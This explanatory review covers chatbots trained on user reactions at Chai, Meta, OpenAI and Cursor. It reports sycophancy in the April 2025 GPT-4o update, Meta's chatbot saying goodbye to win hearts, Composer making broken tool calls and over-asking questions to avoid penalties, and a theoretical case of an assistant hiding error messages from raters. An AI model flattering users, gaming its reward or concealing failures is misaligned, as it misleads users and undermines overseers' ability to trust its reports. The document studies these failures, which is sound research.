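Chai Research, Meta, OpenAI and Cursor have all described training their own chatbots on users' reactions, releasing the results to the same users and measuring what changed. They usually measured the change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to versions of a product and compares what they do. Users' reactions improved in all four cases, but Meta, OpenAI and Cursor also found unintended behavior in their systems.

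### Chai: replies that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app where people talk with chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make these chats more engaging, meaning that users would talk for longer and return more often. Their chatbot was GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, which they had trained further on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland.

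User reactions never changed the chatbot itself. For each message, GPT-J wrote four candidate replies, a small reward model scored them, and the app sent the one with the highest score. The reward model learned from a collection of 50 million partial conversations, and the researchers tried several ways of labelling a reply as good:

- the user went on to send at least a set number of messages;
- the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply;
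- the user gave the reply a high star rating, which the app requested for 5% of replies.

The gain in average conversation length grew by about 11 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training examples, reaching roughly 50% with 24 million examples. The abstract gives a gain of up to 70%, but the largest in the reported experiments is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a different version of GPT-J. The paper seems unfinished in places, with an "X" where some results should be.

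The researchers then followed groups of new users for 30 days. The table shows the change relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

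The table does not support the abstract's claim that the 30% rise in retention resulted from the 70% rise in conversation length. Length was a poor guide even for a company that only wants people to come back, because the best retention came with conversations only 16.8% longer, and the reward that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. The margins of error are about 4.5 points, so the last two retention figures may not differ, but both are clearly above the first.

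Star ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars out of four to 84% of the replies they rated. Rewarding replies that got at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while rewarding only four-star replies lengthened them by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking the best ones.

Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%. People who had not paid could send at most 70 messages a day.

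A few conversations were extremely long (1.2% exceeded 500 messages) and made the average unstable, so Irvine and colleagues calculated it only from conversations of up to 100 messages. This is statistically reasonable, but it leaves out the heaviest use, where a reward for continuing seems most likely to do harm. They took the purpose of a social chatbot to be entertainment and treated longer chats and return visits as signs that users were entertained, but did not measure whether people were better off.

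### Meta: hearts and goodbyes

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, and they do so on about 0.1% of replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these hearts to train the chatbot.

They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active one to two weeks later. When the share of replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up, after adjusting for factors such as how many prompts the person had sent. This is only a correlation. Someone who already enjoys chatbots may both leave hearts and come back, so persuading other people to leave hearts might not make them stay.

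The researchers trained the reward model on a million replies to predict the probability of a heart. Because hearts are so rare, they raised the share of training examples with hearts to 10%. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests. But Meta had not trained any of those ten versions to get hearts, so the correlation is little evidence of what happens when a chatbot is trained to do so.

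The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones. It sometimes penalised proper refusals, because users seldom react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on a separate safety reward instead.

The researchers trained three versions of Llama 3 70B. All three used the same reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3), but the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training moved it towards the highest-scoring one, with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. In the A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

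| Measure | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts, relative to weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Hearts per million replies | about 1,000 | about 1,100 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

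The 28% rise is much too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% rise has a *p*-value of 0.034, but that calculation treats every prompt as independent. One person can send many prompts and leave many hearts, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Han and colleagues describe the helpfulness losses as 4% and 16%, but percentages of a reward model's score are hard to interpret because its zero point is arbitrary. In this type of reward model, a difference of *d* between two replies means that annotators should prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)). A gap of 0.25, the loss at the highest heart weight, corresponds to 56%, and a gap of 0.07 to about 52%. The strongest heart reward therefore made replies somewhat worse by the annotators' standard.

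The most visible side effect was the chatbot's goodbyes. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and the reply that scored well for hearts said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. When a user said their day was going badly, the original model ended its reply by asking what was on their mind, while the higher-scoring reply offered a list of resources instead. When somebody typed gibberish, the version that gave hearts the most weight said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

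Users tend to leave a heart when they say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. Most of those users were presumably leaving anyway, so a warm farewell was the right reply. But the reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, and after training with it, the chatbot said goodbye to users who had just arrived.

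Training on single replies made this worse, because there was no penalty for ending a conversation. Suppose an ordinary reply has a 0.1% chance of a heart and a farewell has a 0.2% chance. Rewarding each reply separately favours the farewell. But if the chatbot asks a question that leads to three more ordinary replies, the four replies together earn an average of 0.004 hearts, twice as many as the farewell. Rewarding the total over the whole conversation would therefore favour the question. It would also favour dragging the conversation out, which is the opposite problem and closer to what Chai rewarded.

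But goodbyes probably explain little of the rise in hearts. If replies with "bye" were still twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% increase must have come from something else, such as the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It is harder to judge whether the new tone was an improvement than to see that a chatbot shouldn't answer a greeting with a goodbye.

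Han and colleagues consider the weight of 0.1 a healthy balance and report no visible reward hacking in the resulting model. That assessment seems generous, since the model's use of "bye" nearly tripled and its follow-up questions halved. They advise trying several weights, and using predicted hearts to block a release only in combination with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

### OpenAI: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

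On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. Users soon complained that the model flattered them absurdly. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea had potential. This behaviour is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or praising users when accuracy or their interests call for something else. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

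OpenAI's fullest account of the April update is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It explains that training combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable results, despite the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

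*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that OpenAI had tested several candidates. Users preferred the replies of one, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users too lavishly. Staff had also set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy, which suggests that the warning was more specific than OpenAI's account indicates.

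OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

OpenAI is certain about this sequence of events but much less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to produce sycophancy. It believed the changes had together weakened the primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly. The company did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time, which would be needed to separate their effects.

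Adding a new reward can weaken an old one's influence without changing the scores it gives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward gives honest criticism of a business plan 0.8 and flattery 0.5, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.3 and 0.7. Criticism wins under the primary reward alone, but if each reward has half the weight, flattery wins by 0.60 to 0.55.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite than OpenAI about the cause. They write that its teams found that the cause was giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. But the thumbs reward added in April cannot be the whole explanation, because the version that OpenAI restored, a late-March update known as GG, was sycophantic too. Chief executive Sam Altman also described "the last couple of" updates as sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose that update's gains in maths, science and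 coding.

Other user signals may have contributed to the earlier problem. The *Wall Street Journal* article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025; excerpted on a blog in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*) reports that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between two replies. ChatGPT showed such pairs millions of times a day. People who worked on the model said that early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved in science or reasoning but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare replies from two models. Some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

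In the same article, someone who worked on the model calls the effect on daily use a "wow" bump. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and, as one remedy, would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. But HH had also done well on daily return visits. If OpenAI had used those visits to measure longer-term satisfaction, they would have been another reason to release HH.

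OpenAI promised to change its release process. Problems with behaviour, including deception and personality, could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. The company would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even small updates. The first promise addresses the April failure most directly, because testers had noticed something that the measurements did not show.

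The *Times* investigation also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine people went to hospital and three died. These cases do not show the effect of the April thumbs reward, because that update was live for only a few days and the reported conversations spanned months. OpenAI also says it is still unclear how far chatbots cause such crises.

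### What OpenAI and Meta did next

OpenAI told the *Journal* that it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less agreeable. Many users found it cold, and the company brought back GPT-4o for paying subscribers. That October, the head of ChatGPT set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by year-end. In December, Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". A spokeswoman said the company balanced user feedback with expert review and safety systems.

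Users also pressed OpenAI to make the model warmer. In February 2026, as some of them pleaded with the company to keep GPT-4o, Fortune (2026) reported that it had taken such preferences into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI had also added settings that let people choose a friendlier tone. These settings affect only the people who choose them, unlike training on the same preference, which would change the model for everyone.

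A second team at Meta became more cautious about rewarding reactions directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, and the main reward came from trained annotators who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart or a thumb, or write a comment.

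Eight versions went live after the public launch, and seven of them increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them when they did. Before and just after the launch, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions also fell, from 26.6% to 5.8%. But general ability fell too. The last version before the launch scored 50.5% on a hard maths benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it was based on.

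Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on conversations with the public scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. Another reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7% of the time. Among real users, use fell by 2.9%, and the replies had become full of emoji. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the model to produce replies that its reward model could not score reliably, and they now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

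They also decided that models predicting user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward, for reasons that recall the Meta AI hearts:

- Users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and save it for the final answer. A model trained on thumbs therefore favours long answers over questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to ChatGPT's sycophancy.
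- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, have a different balance of positive and negative reactions from others, such as generating images. The model can then score the activity and ignore the quality of the reply.
- The user's mood earlier in the conversation can influence the score more than the latest reply does.

The paper includes no measurements of how large each bias is, so the list is best read as experience from one product. The team still predicts whether users will give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but uses these predictions only to help rank candidate replies when choosing training examples. This is weaker optimisation, but it still favours replies predicted to get those reactions.

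Correcting the reward did not always correct the behaviour. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emoji from the reward model's input so that it could no longer reward them. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier replies in the conversation, which means the training conversations need cleaning as well.

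### Cursor: a new version every five hours

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, the AI agent in its code editor, on users' reactions. Composer can read files, run commands and edit a project. In each training cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts their responses into rewards and updates the model's weights. It releases the new version if it passes a set of automated tests. A cycle takes about five hours.

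Updating a model quickly lets it learn from the consequences of its own recent behaviour. Jackson and colleagues expect that training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Nie and colleagues on Meta's character team found some evidence that fresh data helps. People used the characters 10.6% more when the model was trained on conversations from its latest version than when it was trained on conversations from earlier versions.

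Cursor's A/B test of Composer 1.5 found modest improvements.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the project | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, sample sizes or starting rates, so it is hard to say how much these changes mean. The shorter delay may also explain part of the drop in dissatisfaction, since a one-second delay was enough to shorten conversations at Chai.

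Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One involved tool calls, the commands by which the agent reads a file or runs a program. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty by making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and a task has a 20% chance of success. A genuine attempt then receives −0.6 on average, while a broken call receives 0.

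The model learned to make broken calls even though Cursor had thrown those examples away, probably because genuine attempts that failed stayed in the data. Training made those attempts less probable, which left more probability for everything else, including broken calls. Cursor solved the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could be penalized for a bad edit but not for code it never wrote. Clarifying an ambiguous request is often right, but this reward never gave Composer an incentive to stop asking and start editing. According to Jackson and colleagues, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if they had not noticed the trend in their monitoring and changed the reward.

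Training on hearts at Meta had the opposite effect and halved the number of follow-up questions. Neither product's reward took account of whether a particular question was needed. Hearts undervalued questions because users give hearts to messages that end a conversation, while Cursor's reward overvalued them because asking a question carried no risk.

### Do real users expose reward hacking sooner?

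Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product creates more opportunities for reward hacking, since a model can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores its data. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get something done and will be less forgiving than a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Each attempted hack therefore helps the company find the flaw.

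The argument depends on a condition its proponents state: "If our reward truly captures what users want", then raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but reward hacking is what happens when the condition fails. A user's annoyance can correct the model only if the user notices the problem and reacts to it, and the company then counts that reaction against the model.

Cursor's examples do not show this happening. A programmer whose task ended in a broken tool call may well have been annoyed, but Cursor was discarding those examples. In the case of the clarifying questions, the team saw on a chart that the rate of edits was falling, and a team could watch the same chart in a simulation.

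Meta's results were even less favourable. Hearts increased while the helpfulness score fell, and the researchers discovered the goodbyes by reading replies and counting words. The heart data alone would not have revealed the problem.

The GPT-4o update offers the best support for Cursor's position. OpenAI's automated tests had missed the sycophancy, but real use made it obvious within two days of the full release. However, public complaints exposed the problem, while the user reactions OpenAI had measured in its A/B tests favoured the update, so a company that relied only on its reward signal would have kept it.

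Programmers also have an advantage over most chatbot users, because they can run the code and see whether it works. Someone who gets flattering comments on a business plan may not find out for a year whether the plan works. Even in programming, an edit can stay in a project because nobody has checked it. Cursor's argument is therefore strongest for mistakes that users notice soon, and weak for replies that please people but harm them later.

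In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes tell when they are in a simulated environment and then try tricks that earn more reward there. Training on real work removes this problem but exposes real users to any new trick until somebody fixes it. With a five-hour cycle, that fix can come quickly.

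Cursor still uses simulation. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush describes large-scale reinforcement learning in a close imitation of the real Cursor environment. Jackson and colleagues expect live feedback to change as agents take on longer tasks. Users now usually respond within an hour of an edit, but they may soon check in only every few hours and judge a finished piece of work. That judgement should be clearer than a reaction to a single edit, but it would cover many more decisions.

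For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a way to correct individual mistakes within a long task. A call to a tool that does not exist, for example, hardly affects the final reward when it is one of hundreds of calls. Cursor therefore inserts a hint where the mistake occurred, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model towards the probabilities it produces when it sees the hint. This is close to the self-distillation method that Kleine Buening and colleagues used with users' follow-up messages, except that the hint comes from the developer.

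## Why can a good rating go to a reply that did not serve the user?

A rating records how a user reacted to a reply. Training on ratings works only to the extent that this reaction agrees with the user's intent and with their considered judgement, which is how they would judge the reply after learning its consequences. Suppose someone who has just missed a promotion asks a chatbot for a resignation letter. The chatbot writes a fierce one, and the user gives it a thumbs-up. But the user wanted better pay, and the letter did nothing to get it. A month later, with no job and no reference, they wish the chatbot had asked what they wanted the letter to achieve.

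### How the worse reply wins

In an example with invented numbers, a developer tries two styles of reply on a thousand users who ask similar questions. Reply A serves 800 users, and 1% of those press thumbs-up. The other 200 are annoyed, and 5% of them press thumbs-down. Reply B serves only 500, but it is so friendly and confident that all 1,000 users are pleased, and 2% press thumbs-up.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
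|---|---|---|
| Users served | 800 | 500 |
| Thumbs-up | 8 | 20 |
| Thumbs-down | 10 | 0 |
| Share of ratings that are positive | 44% | 100% |

A developer who relies on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will choose B, and testing on a million users instead of a thousand would not change that. A's score is too low because annoyed users rate more often than satisfied ones. Making everyone rate would raise it from 44% to 80%, but B would still score 100% because 500 users don't know, or don't yet know, that it failed them.

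### Few people rate, and they are not typical

If a share *q* of users is satisfied, and satisfied and dissatisfied users rate with probabilities *r₊* and *r₋*, the share of positive ratings is

$$\frac{q\,r_+}{q\,r_+ + (1-q)\,r_-}$$

The share of good ratings equals *q*, the share of satisfied users, only when satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) describe a deployed system whose estimated quality was 34% based on the ratings and 83% after correction. That gap would arise if dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. However, the figures come from the researchers' own earlier filing, and the 83% is also an estimate.

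A correction for uneven rating was tested on UltraFeedback, a public dataset, with GPT-4's scores standing in for the truth. The test simulated users who rated some topics and some reactions more often than others. The plain average of their ratings differed from the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points, while the best corrected version differed by 4 to 13. That version groups conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all conversations rather than its share of ratings.

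Grouping alone was not enough, because the same ratings could come from many unhappy users who seldom rate or from a few who rate often. Versions without outside information about how often users rate still missed by 22 to 33 points. The successful version started from rough assumptions about how often thumbs-ups arrive and how heavily thumbs-downs outnumber them. Even a perfect correction of this kind would recover only the ratings all users would have given if asked, and in the invented example they would all have praised B.

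### Users cannot always see whether the reply was right

When ChatGPT searches the web, users rate its answer without seeing the pages it read. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF learns from people in this position. Let *s* be everything that happened, *G(s)* its true return, and *O(s)* the part the rater sees. The rater has a belief *B(s′|O(s))* about what might have happened and judges by the average over those possibilities:

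$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s'\mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Even with unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns *G*_obs instead of *G*. It therefore trains the policy to maximize *J*_obs, the average of *G*_obs over what the policy does, when the developer wants to maximize *J*, the average of *G*.

The difference between the two averages is how much raters overestimate the policy minus how much they underestimate it. Suppose the policy that is best by the raters' standard is not truly best, and the truly best policy is not best by the raters' standard. The raters' favourite then has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the truly best policy, so the difference between its averages is larger. Lang and colleagues proved that raters must therefore overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. They call the first case "deceptive inflation", because the policy scores better by looking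 better than it is. They call the second "overjustification", because the policy sacrifices real value to show raters something they would otherwise have missed.

Both appear in their examples of an assistant that installs software, leaves the user a log, and can discard error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visible failure is worth −5, a hidden failure −6, and not trying 0. A user who finds nothing in the log about the program, and thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant didn't try, values the result at −1.2. Training then favours hiding the error over showing it, unless the user puts the chance of a hidden failure above 83%. A user who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem. If a successful installation normally leaves no message, this user mistakes the silence for failure, so the assistant learns to print a long log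 that the user doesn't want.

A developer could only partly fix this by modelling what raters can see. Two different return functions can give the same average over everything the rater thinks possible, in which case feedback cannot distinguish them. In the installation example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was discarding errors, so feedback cannot rule out a return function that rewards discarding them. In four small tests with a simulated rater, standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version given the rater's beliefs found it in three, though the researchers consider one of those successes luck.

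The theorem compares ideal policies, so it doesn't predict how far a real training run will go. It also assumes a rater who doesn't know how the system behaves. Ordinary users are far from knowing the policy exactly or reasoning perfectly, but a rater who did both would give accurate feedback on average, because they would already expect the hidden errors.

### The rating comes before the consequences

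A thumbs-up usually arrives within seconds, while the results of advice about a job or a relationship may take weeks. The best evidence on what this does to ratings comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by the AI company Anthropic and academic partners. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower a user:

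- distorting beliefs, for example by confirming that the user is under surveillance;
- taking over value judgements, for example by ruling that a partner is "toxic";
- taking over personal actions, for example by scripting every message to a romantic interest.

The study mostly measures the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows what happened afterwards. The most common severe kind was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

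Sharma and colleagues applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm were more likely than average to get a thumbs-up, for all three kinds. But ratings were well below average when the transcript contained signs that users had acted or made judgements against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted, then told Claude "it wasn't me". When there were signs that users had adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average, and most of the users who had acted on such beliefs showed no regret.

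This is consistent with ratings falling only after people discover a problem. However, the researchers identified harmful actions partly by looking for regret, so low ratings in that group are not surprising. We also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, since people in a crisis may have been grateful for the company rather than the distortion.

The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from a chatbot, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to choose among them. Choosing from more replies barely changed the share of disempowering ones. The reward model did not favor such replies, as users seemed to, but it did not select against them either.

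### Agreement is pleasant in itself

People may also like a reply simply because it takes their side. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested eleven models from seven developers and found that they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

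Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested the effects. In two, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how the supportive version changed the average answers compared with the critical one.

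| | Imagined dispute, two experiments | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one is in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They had more trust in the supportive chatbot's competence and integrity, and in the live chats they were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many called it "objective" or "fair". Telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not significantly weaken its effect on their judgement.

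Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because participants tended to read neutral replies as support. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect a dislike of criticism more than a liking for praise. In the live chats, no outsider had judged who was in the wrong, so support may sometimes have been the accurate response. The imagined disputes avoid that problem, but participants had nothing at stake in them. All participants were in the United States, and the study measured their intentions, not what they later did.

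### What people choose and what they plan

The signals that Chai used, such as whether a user continues a chat, are not deliberate judgements. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, explain why such behaviour can mislead even a company that cares only about its users' welfare. They compare the company to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after a guest empties it, when the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

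Their model, which they built for social media, splits a user into an impulsive self and a planning self. After each item, the impulsive self takes the next one automatically with probability *p*. Otherwise the planning self decides. It gains an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, which happens after any given item with probability 1 − *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The planning self thus wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and impulse adds another *p*/(1 − *p*) that it doesn't want. The expected value of a session is

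$$\frac{v-W}{1-q} - W\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The table applies the model to exchanges with a chatbot, with invented values of *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Version of the chatbot | *q* | *p* | Average exchanges | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| More useful | 0.875 | 0.5 | 9 | 7 |
| More tempting | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| More tempting still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | −4 |

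The useful version and the tempting version both lengthen the average conversation from six exchanges to nine, so an A/B test of length would not distinguish them. With the last version, the user's planning self would rather not start a conversation. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why heavy users sometimes delete their accounts abruptly after a long rise in every engagement measure. They also warn against treating all impulsive appeal as harmful, since guests can keep eating salad on impulse without harm if the host keeps refilling it.

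### One average for different people

Even when every rating is accurate, averaging them can favor a reply that is nobody's first choice. Suppose half of a coding assistant's users want only the code and half want an explanation (the scores are again invented). Bare code gets 5 out of 5 from the first half and 1 from the second, for an average of 3. A full explanation gets the opposite scores and the same average. Code with a few vague comments gets 3.5 from everyone, so it has the highest average. A system that found out what each user wanted could have gotten 5 from both groups.

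A thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't record how much is at stake, so a majority's slight preference can outweigh serious harm to a minority. If 70% of users slightly prefer a brief answer about a medicine and 30% misunderstand it and take the wrong dose, the brief answer still wins a majority vote.

### Why optimisation widens the gap

So far the errors have only affected how a developer compares a few replies. Optimisation selects for high ratings, so it also selects for errors that raise them. A reply's rating is *R* = *V* + *E*, where *V* is its true value to the user and *E* is the error. If a chatbot produces *n* replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest rating, that reply can come top because *V* is high, *E* is high, or both.

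If *V* and *E* are independent and normally distributed, the expected true value of a reply with rating *r* is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid R=r] = \mu_V + (r-\mu_V-\mu_E)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

where *μ_V* and *μ_E* are the means. With both means at 0 and both variances at 1, half of the winner's expected rating is error.

| Replies to choose from | Winner's rating | True value | Error |
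|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where it occurs even though the predictive model is accurate on average and was trained on randomised data. The search moves to options with little data, where the model's errors are largest.

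In the table, the true value still rises, just by less than the ratings suggest. Optimisation can make replies worse if large errors tend to go with poor replies. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible replies:

| Reply | How often the model writes it | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
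| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Between the two common replies, the reward picks the better one. The third reply is the worst, but it has some feature that the reward model overvalues. Drawing several replies and keeping the one with the highest reward gives these averages:

| Replies drawn | Reward | True acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
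| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 50 | 0.633 | 0.582 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Light selection for high reward improves the replies because it filters out poor ones that earn a low reward. Heavier selection nearly always picks a reply that earns a high reward without serving the user. The reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would not know when to stop.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first measured this rise and fall systematically. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the human. It labelled pairs of replies, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. As the researchers optimised against a small model, the large one's score rose and then fell. For choosing the best of *n* replies, the curve was

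$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*. Larger reward models and more data raised the peak. In their reinforcement learning runs, a penalty for drifting from the original policy had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues show that independent noise would not cause such a fall if both the noise and the true value were normally distributed. They do not rule out other kinds of noise, but they mainly blame replies unlike those the reward model had learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, it would go on rewarding length past the point where length helps.

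Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. The current successor is Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who ask how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

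$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

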